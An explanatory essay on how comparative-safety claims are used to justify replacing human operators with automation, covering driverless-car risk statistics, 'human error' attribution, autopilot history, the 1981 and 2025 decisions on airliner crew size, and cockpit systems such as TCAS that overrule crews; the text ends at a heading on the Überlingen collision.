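# How safety arguments are used to justify replacing human judgment with AI

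## The claim that machines are safer than people, and what it has to show

People who want to hand a task from a person to a machine often argue that the machine makes fewer mistakes, so fewer people will get hurt. Reporters made this case for the first aircraft autopilots in 1914, and others now make it for driverless cars, diagnostic software and weapons that choose their own targets. Such a comparative-safety claim combines a measurement with a recommendation: the machine does less harm at a task than the people who now do it, so their role should shrink or end.

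The harm in question can be very large. Road crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year, by the World Health Organization count that Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, cite. The two philosophers add that every engineer's presentation on driverless vehicles they had seen began with a figure for road deaths. In full, the argument that usually follows runs like this:

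1. People cause most of the harm that occurs in the task.
2. The machine errs less than they do.
3. The difference holds in real use.
4. Removing the person costs nothing of comparable weight.
5. Therefore the person should go.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Accident files can support the premise that people cause most of the harm, because investigators record what people did before things went wrong, but they contain no information about a machine that was not there. To learn whether the machine makes fewer errors, someone has to count its errors and those of a human baseline, the people it is compared with, such as average drivers or two-pilot crews.

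Whether a machine counts as safer than people can depend on which people it is compared with. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of drivers, the young and the reckless, cause most road deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. If ten people drive equal distances, and nine have a rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles while the tenth has a rate of 6.5, their average is 1.1. A machine with a rate of 0.8 would be safer than that average but less safe than nine of the ten drivers.

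A good test result then has to hold in the places, times, weather and kinds of case that the machine will meet in daily use. A sudden hailstorm or unexpected roadworks can quickly make a safe road unsafe. Other people's reactions matter too. According to Sparrow and Howard, most collisions in early trials of driverless cars happened when the car stopped and the people around it had not expected it to.

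Working out what would be lost by removing the person requires listing what the person contributes, such as catching faults or being accountable for the outcome. Accident statistics are a poor source for this because they don't include the accidents that people prevented.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises compare a person alone with a machine alone. A person working with the machine may do better than either, and in that case the same evidence is a reason to keep both.

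### Assistance, supervision and displacement

Under assistance, the machine warns or advises and the person still decides. Under supervision, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in. Under displacement, the person loses the decision or the power to stop it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Sparrow and Howard interpret levels 1 to 3 as needing human supervision and levels 4 and 5 as not needing it.

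Safety data from one arrangement of people and machines do not carry over to another. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, explains that developers almost always test autonomous cars with a trained operator behind the wheel. Afterwards the developers work out what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. The crash count therefore describes the car and operator together, and it is only as reliable about the car alone as the developer's reconstruction.

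Sparrow and Howard argue that it is dangerous to rely on ordinary people to supervise a driverless car. Someone supervising a car that is 99.9 percent reliable will soon stop paying attention, and will then need at least 2 seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand the situation again. That is too long if a child runs out from behind a parked car. Sparrow and Howard conclude that the safest driverless car to sell is one that requires nothing of the people inside it. Because this argument for replacing human drivers rests on inattention, it could hold even where a fully alert person would improve on the machine. But they grant that trained professionals such as airline pilots can resist losing attention to some extent, so the argument does not apply unchanged to a cockpit or an operating theatre.

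### "Human error" as a label

Advocates of automation usually cite a percentage when they claim that people cause most of the harm. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, reviewed about sixty years of research on human error and found that writers in safety-critical fields commonly attribute between 50 and 90 percent of accidents to human failure. The usual figure for US road crashes is 94 percent. Read and colleagues find it unsurprising that such numbers are used to justify replacing people.

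Their doubts about the numbers go back to the Second World War. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, studied the B-17 bomber, which had more than its share of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, adjacent and used one after the other, and pilots busy with landing were retracting the gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. This and related work on cockpit controls virtually eliminated the errors. An investigator could have correctly attributed every one of those crash landings to pilot error, but the remedy was to redesign the controls.

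Many safety researchers treat "human error" as a label applied after an accident by someone who has decided where to stop tracing the chain of events. People act on what they know at the time, with the goals and constraints they have then, so a choice that looks like a blunder in hindsight may have been reasonable when it was made. Read and colleagues want investigators to ask instead how the human and technical parts of a system failed together.

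The claim that machines are safer than people has some basis, because an autonomous car is never drunk, distracted or tired. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. They warn against adding these figures, because a crash can involve several of these factors and may not have been caused by any of them.

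Even an accurate figure for the share of crashes that people cause would not show how often a machine would err. Suppose that 100 crashes occur over some amount of driving and that people cause 90 of them. A machine that takes over removes those 90 but adds crashes of its own. The total falls to 40 if the machine adds 30 and rises to 130 if it adds 120.

The human share of crashes can also rise while people improve. For example, 50 crashes might come from mechanical faults and 50 from human mistakes. If better engineering cuts the mechanical crashes to 5 and better training cuts the human ones to 20, the human share rises from 50 to 80 percent, though people cause fewer than half as many crashes as before.

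### Praise for the autopilot, blame for the pilot

Something similar happened in aviation. US investigators attributed most airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to pilots or crews, while cockpit automation was growing and flying was becoming safer. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces the pattern back to the beginnings of powered flight. Elish and Hwang wrote the history for the research institute Data & Society, with driverless cars in mind.

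Lawrence Sperry's automatic pilot first flew successfully in 1913. A gyroscope sensed the aircraft's position, and a motor pulled the cables that moved the control surfaces. In 1914 a newspaper headline read, "Long-sought aeroplane stabilizer invented at last!" A 1916 headline called a similar device "foolproof". In 1946 a Chicago reporter wrote of a new autopilot that the "human element is almost removed". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic on instructions from punched cards, and *Time* magazine reported that a machine known as "the Brain" did the work while most of the crew played cards and read books.

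Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give them final authority over it, and Elish and Hwang found that courts have consistently upheld this. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed after its pilot tried to land in the wake of a large jet. The court attributed the crash to the pilot's misuse of the instruments and decision not to switch on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. When relatives of crash victims sued an autopilot maker over an unguarded switch, the company won because its manual had warned about the switch. Manufacturers have sometimes lost, however, as when a jury found that a Piper aircraft's autopilot had malfunctioned as it disengaged. Such verdicts are rare, partly because a crash tends to destroy the evidence.

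Certification rules also rely on a human to step in when the automation fails. If the autopilot malfunctions in the climb, cruise or descent, a designer must allow for a three-second delay between the pilot recognising the malfunction and starting to correct it. The delay is one second during manoeuvres and the approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind either number. Both delays are also measured from recognition, so the rule leaves out the time that a bored or distracted pilot takes to notice the malfunction.

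Accident reports also emphasized pilot error. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed soon after take-off in 1934, the official report listed the probable cause as "pilot error" because the pilot had not tried the other fuel tank. It also noted that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it burned. After Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard, news reports led with the pilots' mistakes. They mentioned further down that ice had blocked the speed sensors, a known fault that Airbus had yet to fix, and that the autopilot had then disconnected.

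Elish and Hwang describe a system in which everyone regards automation as superior until something goes wrong, at which point the human is considered superior and has to take over. If a joint failure of the crew and the machine is then recorded as a human failure, safety comparisons based on those records will overstate the harm that people cause and understate the harm that a machine acting alone might do. Their history cannot show how large this distortion is, because they worked from press cuttings and selected court cases and had no sample of accidents to reclassify. It is also not evidence against autopilots, since flying became much safer as automation spread.

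### Should human driving end?

Sparrow and Howard take the argument further than most engineers would. They argue that people may perhaps risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because it has seen no other way to get the benefits of motor travel, but it does not tolerate greater danger, which is why the public supports laws against drink-driving. Once a driverless car can make the same journey at a lower risk to third parties, anyone who drives adds an unnecessary risk. At that point, they argue, "the human driver will be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", and manual driving should become illegal.

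People who quote the safety argument for driverless cars tend to forget that it can also count against them. Sparrow and Howard hold that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are not safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard also consider whether driverless cars need only be safer than the average driver. Someone who judges policy by its total consequences will want the cars as soon as they meet that standard, because road deaths would then fall. Someone who thinks in terms of duties to individuals will object that careful drivers would be giving up some of their own safety for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard side with the first view for public policy. They expect the question to fade quickly because they think a machine that can beat the average driver will soon beat the best one, but this is an engineering forecast that their moral argument does not establish.

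They expect the change to reach the law through the courts, when an injured person sues a driver for taking control from a safer system. A judge already came close to this in *Klein*, by counting a pilot's choice not to use the autopilot as the cause of a crash.

Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, object that Sparrow and Howard assert the comparison with drunkenness without arguing for it, and they propose a principle. If two means to an end are equally available, and comparable in cost and effectiveness, a person must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury. Applied to cars, the principle forbids human driving only when four conditions hold: autonomous cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes about as well, and put others at less risk. Only the last condition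 concerns safety, and for it Bhargava and Berkey offer mainly grounds for optimism, including the estimate that human error causes at least 90 percent of crashes. As the arithmetic above shows, that estimate cannot establish that autonomous cars are safer.

Opponents of a ban can draw on John Stuart Mill, who held that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. A drive for pleasure puts strangers at some risk, X, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong. Someone who drives by hand when an autonomous car with risk Y was available adds only X minus Y, which is less than X. They can argue that this smaller addition cannot be wrong if the larger one is not. The dispute depends on whether risk is counted per trip or across a population. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile trip carries roughly one chance in nine million of a death, which looks trivial. Bhargava and Berkey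 count across populations, and on that scale they regard even a 5 or 10 percent difference in risk as significant. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, fails to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement but justifies one on consequentialist grounds.

### Rates, zero counts and total harm

Both sides of that dispute assume a machine that is safer. Finding out whether one is takes three calculations.

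An accident count means little until it is divided by exposure, the amount of activity that produced it, such as miles, departures, flight hours or patients. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock use as their human baseline. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's autonomous cars drove about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 0.014 deaths, so ordinary drivers would almost certainly have had none either.

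The rule of three estimates how much a clean record proves. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons whose patients had so far suffered no disaster. If an event has not happened in n trials, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can therefore rule out a death rate above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a lower one.

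If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives the rule p ≈ 3/n. Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, because a side effect that nobody has seen may still exist, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

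For cars, each mile counts as a trial. The upper bound falls to the human rate when 3/n = 1.09/100,000,000, which makes n about 275 million miles without a single death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars would need six weeks, so the obstacle is the size of the fleet. By the same rule, the upper bound from Google's 1.3 million miles was about 210 times the human death rate.

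Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that a self-driving fleet's fatality rate is no worse than the human one. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is better than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, if the fleet really is 20 percent better and the test is to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

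| What the test would show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one (80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The table, with figures from Kalra and Paddock, shows why developers prefer to report crashes and injuries, which happen often enough to compare. These then serve as a proxy for deaths, the harm that matters most, but a car could in principle reduce minor collisions without reducing fatal ones. The comparison also changes over time, because human drivers' death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely through better vehicle design. A machine that beat the drivers of one decade might only match those of the next.

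Even an accurate error rate does not measure total harm, which is the number of decisions times the error rate times the harm per error. Automation can change all three. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that travel by people who cannot easily drive now, such as the elderly and people with disabilities, could increase vehicle miles by up to 14 percent. Suppose driverless cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths per mile and miles rise by the full 14 percent. Total deaths are then multiplied by 0.90 × 1.14, or about 1.03, so they rise by about 3 percent even though each mile is safer. To keep deaths from rising, the cars would have to be a little over 12 percent safer per mile. The new journeys benefit the people who make them, and a regulator may accept some extra deaths in exchange for that mobility, but a promise of fewer deaths would have been false.

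A machine that makes fewer errors than a person can still do more harm if its errors are worse. If it makes half as many mistakes and each is three times as harmful, it does one and a half times the damage.

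## How many pilots an airliner needs: the decisions of 1981 and 2025

In the 1940s some long-distance aircraft carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots. Better instruments and automation have since taken over the first three jobs, leaving two pilots at the controls of an airliner. A government or regulator has twice asked experts whether a smaller crew would be as safe. In 1981 a US presidential task force decided that a new generation of jets did not need a flight engineer. In 2025 researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a plan to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise, and concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two.

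### The fight over the third seat

Airlines and pilots both had money at stake in crew size long before 1981. In 1930, when US regulators were about to require a copilot on three-engined airliners, an executive at Colonial Airways called carrying so many crew "an economic absurdity". The regulators backed down, but a year later they required a copilot on larger aircraft. Nick Komons, historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells the story in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981).

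After a run of crashes in 1947, the US safety rulemaker required a flight engineer on every four-engined airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Komons calls it an odd rule. The lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and the weight limit left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, the plane involved in most of them. He suspects the rulemakers wanted to spare the airlines the expense.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) feared that jets would put its members out of work, because a Boeing 707 could do the work of three propeller-driven DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots in the cockpit. The union argued on safety grounds that every seat in a jet cockpit should go to a pilot. American Airlines had already promised the third seat to its engineers, who belonged to a rival union. To avoid a strike, the airline added a fourth man on full pay with no meaningful duties, whom people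 in the industry called the "featherbird".

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that their proposed minimum crew could operate the aircraft safely. The DC-9 and the Boeing 737 passed with two pilots, although union contracts kept a third on the 737 at several airlines. In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger and more automated DC-9, for a crew of two. ALPA objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-man task force 120 days to review the decision and advise on the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767.

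### What each side argued

According to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), the unions argued that a third crew member gave an extra margin when the pilots were overloaded, watched for other aircraft in crowded skies, and could help if a pilot collapsed. They did not say that two-person crews were unsafe. They added that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and could create work as well as remove it. ALPA conceded that the third seat might one day be unnecessary.

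The manufacturers and most airlines answered that automation had already taken over the flight engineer's work. They said a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others, and that two people coordinate better than three. They also argued that if the flight engineer collapsed, a pilot would have to leave the controls to deal with him, whereas in a two-person cockpit the remaining pilot could reach everything.

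McLucas and his colleagues came from outside the dispute. He had run the FAA and the Air Force, Drinkwater was a NASA test pilot, and Leaf was an Air Force general. They rejected the idea that either side was arguing only from self-interest. They reasoned that pilots would lose their jobs if needless costs ruined the airlines, and that airlines would lose passengers if they cut a crew member needed for safety. That is a good reason to think neither side wanted crashes, but either could still have favoured its own interests where the difference in risk was too small to notice. The task force did find that pilots used to three-person cockpits doubted that two-person cockpits were as safe, while pilots used to two-person cockpits thought they were.

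### The rival accident studies

The FAA compared accident rates after excluding accidents that a crew could not have influenced, and found a significantly lower rate for two-person crews. The task force found that the agency had applied this exclusion inconsistently. Applying it properly removed another 50 accidents, after which two-person crews had a slightly higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

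Boeing claimed that worldwide records from 1959 to 1980 showed a clear safety advantage for two-person crews. The task force accepted Boeing's data but rejected its conclusion. It found that even in accidents involving crew error, there was usually no sign that the number of people had mattered. Often only the pilot at the controls would have had time to act.

ALPA complained that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents for reasons unrelated to crew size. But ALPA then skewed the comparison the other way by adding propeller-driven airliners with a high crew-related accident rate to the two-person group. A 1969 study by ALPA and United Air Lines reported that a third crew member on the 737 spotted more traffic than either pilot. The task force gave this little weight because everyone in those cockpits had a stake in the result.

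### The task force's own count

McLucas and colleagues then started again from raw data. They counted 74 of the 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 as crew-related, meaning that federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or a factor. They measured exposure in both departures and flight hours.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
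|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews but more per hour, because their flights were shorter. Dividing a group's rate per departure by its rate per hour gives its average flight time, which was about 55 minutes for two-person crews (2.86 ÷ 3.09) and about 1 hour 50 minutes for three-person crews (6.28 ÷ 3.47). Three-person crews flew almost twice as many hours per take-off, so counting by the hour nearly halves their rate relative to that of two-person crews.

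The task force preferred to measure accident rates by departures rather than flight hours because most accidents happen near airports, and crew-related ones happened most often during take-off and landing. A long cruise adds hours but little of that danger. The choice is sound for this purpose, though it also favours two-person crews.

The only statistically significant difference in the table was in all accidents per departure, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on the Boeing 747. The comparison also mixes the effect of crew size with that of aircraft type, because the two-person crews flew short-haul twinjets while the three-person crews flew everything from the 727 to the 747. Only the 737 flew with both crew sizes, and the task force found no significant difference between them. However, three-person 737s made only about a tenth of twinjet departures around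 1980, so that comparison could have revealed only a large effect.

The task force's staff went back to the investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents to learn whether an extra person would have helped. They could not tell, because the files described what had happened but not why, and none of them addressed crew size.

### From "indistinguishable" to "at least as safe"

The task force called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable". It stressed that this finding rested on more than 14 years and over 19 million departures by two-person crews, a longer period than the table covers. It therefore judged aircraft with two-person crews to be "at least as safe".

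That conclusion goes further than the statistics support. Two records can be indistinguishable because the crews are equally safe, or because there are too few accidents to reveal a difference. To support "at least as safe", medical researchers would run a non-inferiority test, in which they decide in advance how much worse the new method could acceptably be and then check that the data rule out anything worse than that. The task force set no such margin.

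The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference in safety could have gone undetected. If two-person crews made *a* million departures and three-person crews *b* million, then 2.86*a* + 6.28*b* = 230 and 1.46*a* + 1.73*b* = 74. This gives about 16 million and 29 million departures, with about 23 and 51 crew-related accidents. The two-person rate per departure was therefore 0.84 times the three-person rate. With counts this small, the 95 percent margin of error is a factor of about 1.6 either way, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4. Measured by the hour, the two-person rate was 1.65 times the three-person rate, a difference right at the threshold of statistical significance.

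Other records gave mixed results. In NASA's confidential reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. But three-person crews reported more near-collisions, 25 per million departures compared with 15. They may have had more close calls, or three people may see more aircraft than two. When three-person crews noticed the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37 percent of cases. The task force decided that voluntary reports like these could not settle the question.

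The evidence for the DC-9-80 also included a flight-test programme of more than 1,000 hours. It included simulated airline schedules on which crews worked three days in a row and dealt with equipment failures and a pilot's collapse. The test pilots unanimously agreed that two people could fly the aircraft safely. ALPA counted numerous errors in the same logs under conditions that the FAA called low workload, and asked how many there would be under high workload. The union also wanted each new aircraft tested in a simulator with both crew sizes. The task force refused, arguing that no practical experiment could separate the effect of one more person from the effects of training, procedures and cockpit design.

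The evidence did establish that any benefit from a third crew member was too small to show up in tens of millions of flights, which was a reasonable basis for not requiring one. The task force unanimously approved a two-person crew for the DC-9-80 and found that the 757 and 767, which were still in development, could "potentially" fly safely with two. ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the decision.

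### One pilot awake, one asleep

The current dispute is about long flights. Airlines now carry extra pilots on these flights, and the pilots take turns resting so that two are always at the controls. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), only two pilots would make such a flight, and during the cruise one would fly while the other slept. Single-pilot operations, a more distant idea, would have one pilot fly from take-off to landing. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

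Aircraft manufacturers brought the proposal to EASA. They argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training can make up for the absent colleague. In a 2022 presentation Airbus listed seven aims for its design:

1. manage incapacitation and drowsiness;
2. simplify the cockpit and reduce workload;
3. give the pilot more help with system failures;
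4. make the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events;
5. reduce the risk of error;
6. preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities;
7. allow a safe lavatory break.

Supporters also say that pilots would be less tired, because they would have more chances to sleep, and that airlines would need fewer of them. EASA's guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but an eMCO rest would last two hours or more.

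The manufacturers' proposal has to meet a standard that aviation regulators call an equivalent level of safety. One pilot need not do everything that two can if other measures, such as help from the ground or a better cockpit, keep the operation as a whole at least as safe as today's. EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could meet this standard.

### How the study worked

Dutch and German aerospace research centres led the work, and *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the results together. The researchers first described how two pilots deal with 25 situations, including a change of route, an engine failure, a fire, a sick passenger and a bomb threat. They then worked through each situation again with one pilot asleep, looking for steps that nobody would be there to perform.

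One problem the method can find involves a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person then has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot in the cockpit can put on a mask at once, but the sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and find a mask within those seconds. It is not known whether that is possible.

The team also ran two simulator experiments. It used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. In an A350 simulator, crews dealt with normal flight, a complex system failure and a medical emergency in the cabin. The procedure allowed the resting pilot 150 minutes away from the cockpit. For 15 minutes after waking, that pilot could not touch the controls or take part in decisions.

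### Incapacitation

If the only pilot awake collapses, another person or a machine has to notice. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues treat that as the performance a machine would have to match, and they found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. A system that watches for unusual control inputs has little data during cruise, because a pilot may do nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they might miss a pilot who was confused but conscious, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

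*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. A pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot took over and landed safely. Charter and similar operations had 32 such events and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These counts don't account for how much flying each group did, and charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways, so the data do not show how much risk a second pilot removes.

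Fatigue is a much more common problem than collapse. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, which includes extreme tiredness, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This weakens the argument that eMCO would relieve fatigue. One pilot may be fresher after resting, but the other has to spend about two hours alone with little to do.

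### Waking up and checking

Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, lasted up to 35 minutes in earlier research, more than twice the recovery time that the experiments allowed. The project's A320 experiment found no effect of an interrupted rest on how well crews handled an engine fire. This result is weak evidence of safety because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

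Most participants in the failure experiments struggled to wait out the recovery period, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, particularly for a captain who wakes to an emergency. People are also poor judges of their own grogginess. A rule that keeps half-awake pilots from making decisions would therefore probably fail in an emergency, when it is most needed.

When two pilots are awake, each checks what the other does. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was found only when the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. A single case can't show how often such errors would happen, but it shows what the second pilot is for. Software can check predictable things, such as whether a setting is out of range, but Rutten and colleagues found no equipment or procedure that could replace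 a colleague's check on a judgment.

Some obstacles were more practical. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout the segment in case of turbulence, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks.

### What the manufacturers did not provide

At several points the researchers could go no further because the manufacturers had given them no details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, including the equipment that would monitor the lone pilot's condition and the displays that would bring a returning pilot up to date. They knew Airbus's seven aims for the design, but not how it would achieve them. The manufacturers may have withheld the details for commercial reasons, and some of the systems may not have been finished.

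Rutten and colleagues therefore concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This finding concerns the state of the evidence and does not mean that eMCO has proved dangerous. EASA adds that the study took today's cockpits as its reference and that the result holds "within the limits of the research". A manufacturer with a working pilot monitor could reasonably say that nobody has tested it, but not that it has passed a test.

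### Who would save money

The unions describe eMCO as a cost-saving measure. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) says the purpose is to extend the limits on pilots' flying time by counting on longer rests in flight. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA for the assembly of the UN's aviation body, makes the same charge. These international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers also argue that new pilots learn the job by flying beside experienced ones, and that airlines would lose part of this training just as many senior pilots retire.

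In the EASA study, by contrast, Rutten and colleagues assumed that the legal limits on flying time would stay as they are, so they expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new systems and training. The savings depend on changing the rules to let two pilots fly for longer. The unions have an economic interest too, since fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs, so their safety arguments need the same scrutiny as the manufacturers'.

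ALPA says that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights, and that 99.9994 percent of the malfunctions in which they intervene do not lead to an accident. Accident files miss these successes. But every airline flight in the figures had two pilots, so we cannot tell from them how many of the malfunctions one pilot would have handled, or how many would have ended harmlessly without intervention. Like the percentage of accidents attributed to human error, which counts pilots' failures instead of their successes, the 99.9994 percent figure is little evidence of how a machine would do.

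### The position in 2026

EASA has set aside reduced crews for now. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) describes the decision as a pause until new cockpit technology is proven. The agency plans to introduce such technology, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, in cockpits that still have two pilots. It is also preparing for more AI on the flight deck. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is moving toward requirements specific to each field of use.

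In September 2026 the US regulator, the FAA, ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Business jets are not airliners, and the case provides little evidence about cockpit automation. It is relevant to the compensating measures that eMCO relies on, though, because a permission that depends on special conditions is safe only if crews follow them.

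The unions still campaign for two pilots at every stage of every flight. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

### Why one change passed and the other did not

The main difference between the two decisions is experience. By 1981 two-person jets had been in airline service for more than 14 years, so the task force could count accidents. No airline has flown eMCO, and it would take a long time to show from accident counts that it is safe. According to figures that ALPA quotes, airlines worldwide made 31 million flights in 2022 and had seven fatal accidents. By the rule of three, it would take about 13 million eMCO flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the eMCO rate was no higher than the 2022 rate. Regulators will therefore have to judge eMCO mainly on tests of its parts.

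The jobs at issue also differed. The flight engineer mainly managed systems that designers had since automated or simplified, and after the engineer left, two pilots could still check each other and take over for each other. Under eMCO, the pilots would lose this mutual checking and backup for hours at a time. Automation has a better record at managing systems than at noticing that a pilot is confused or has chosen the wrong airport.

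The two groups also treated missing evidence differently. In 1981 the task force could not confirm Boeing's forecasts of the reliability of the 757's new electronics, but it saw no reason to expect them to be less reliable than existing equipment and let the project proceed to certification. In 2025 the researchers refused to assume that undisclosed systems would work. Much of the difference comes from the questions they had to answer. The task force asked whether safety justified adding a third person, and EASA asked whether one pilot could be shown to match two, so in both cases doubt favored a crew of two. The 1981 approach would have been much riskier for eMCO, where a failure of the new equipment could leave nobody in control.

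EASA's plan to prove the technology with two pilots on board will produce some of the missing evidence. If a monitor runs for years beside two pilots, the time it takes to detect that one of them is unwell can be compared with the 90 seconds a colleague takes. But tests with two alert pilots cannot measure how well one pilot copes after two hours alone, or how soon a sleeping colleague can help.

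## Aircraft systems that overrule their crews

An airline that left only one pilot awake in the cockpit would rely on machines to cover for the other. Some aircraft systems already go further and take priority over a person's commands. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, even when an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters pull up automatically when they are about to hit the ground. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people.

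### How TCAS pairs its orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), called ACAS in international rules, works independently of ground radar. A unit in each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed. Every second, it calculates how long remains until each one is at its closest.

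Above about 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft are still on course to pass too close with 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

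The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand. The design assumes that they start within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If the gap between the aircraft does not open, a second order calls for 2,500 feet per minute and allows only 2.5 seconds to react. Pairing the orders makes each manoeuvre more effective, but it creates a danger if one crew does the opposite of its order, because both aircraft then head the same way.

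### The collision at Überlingen

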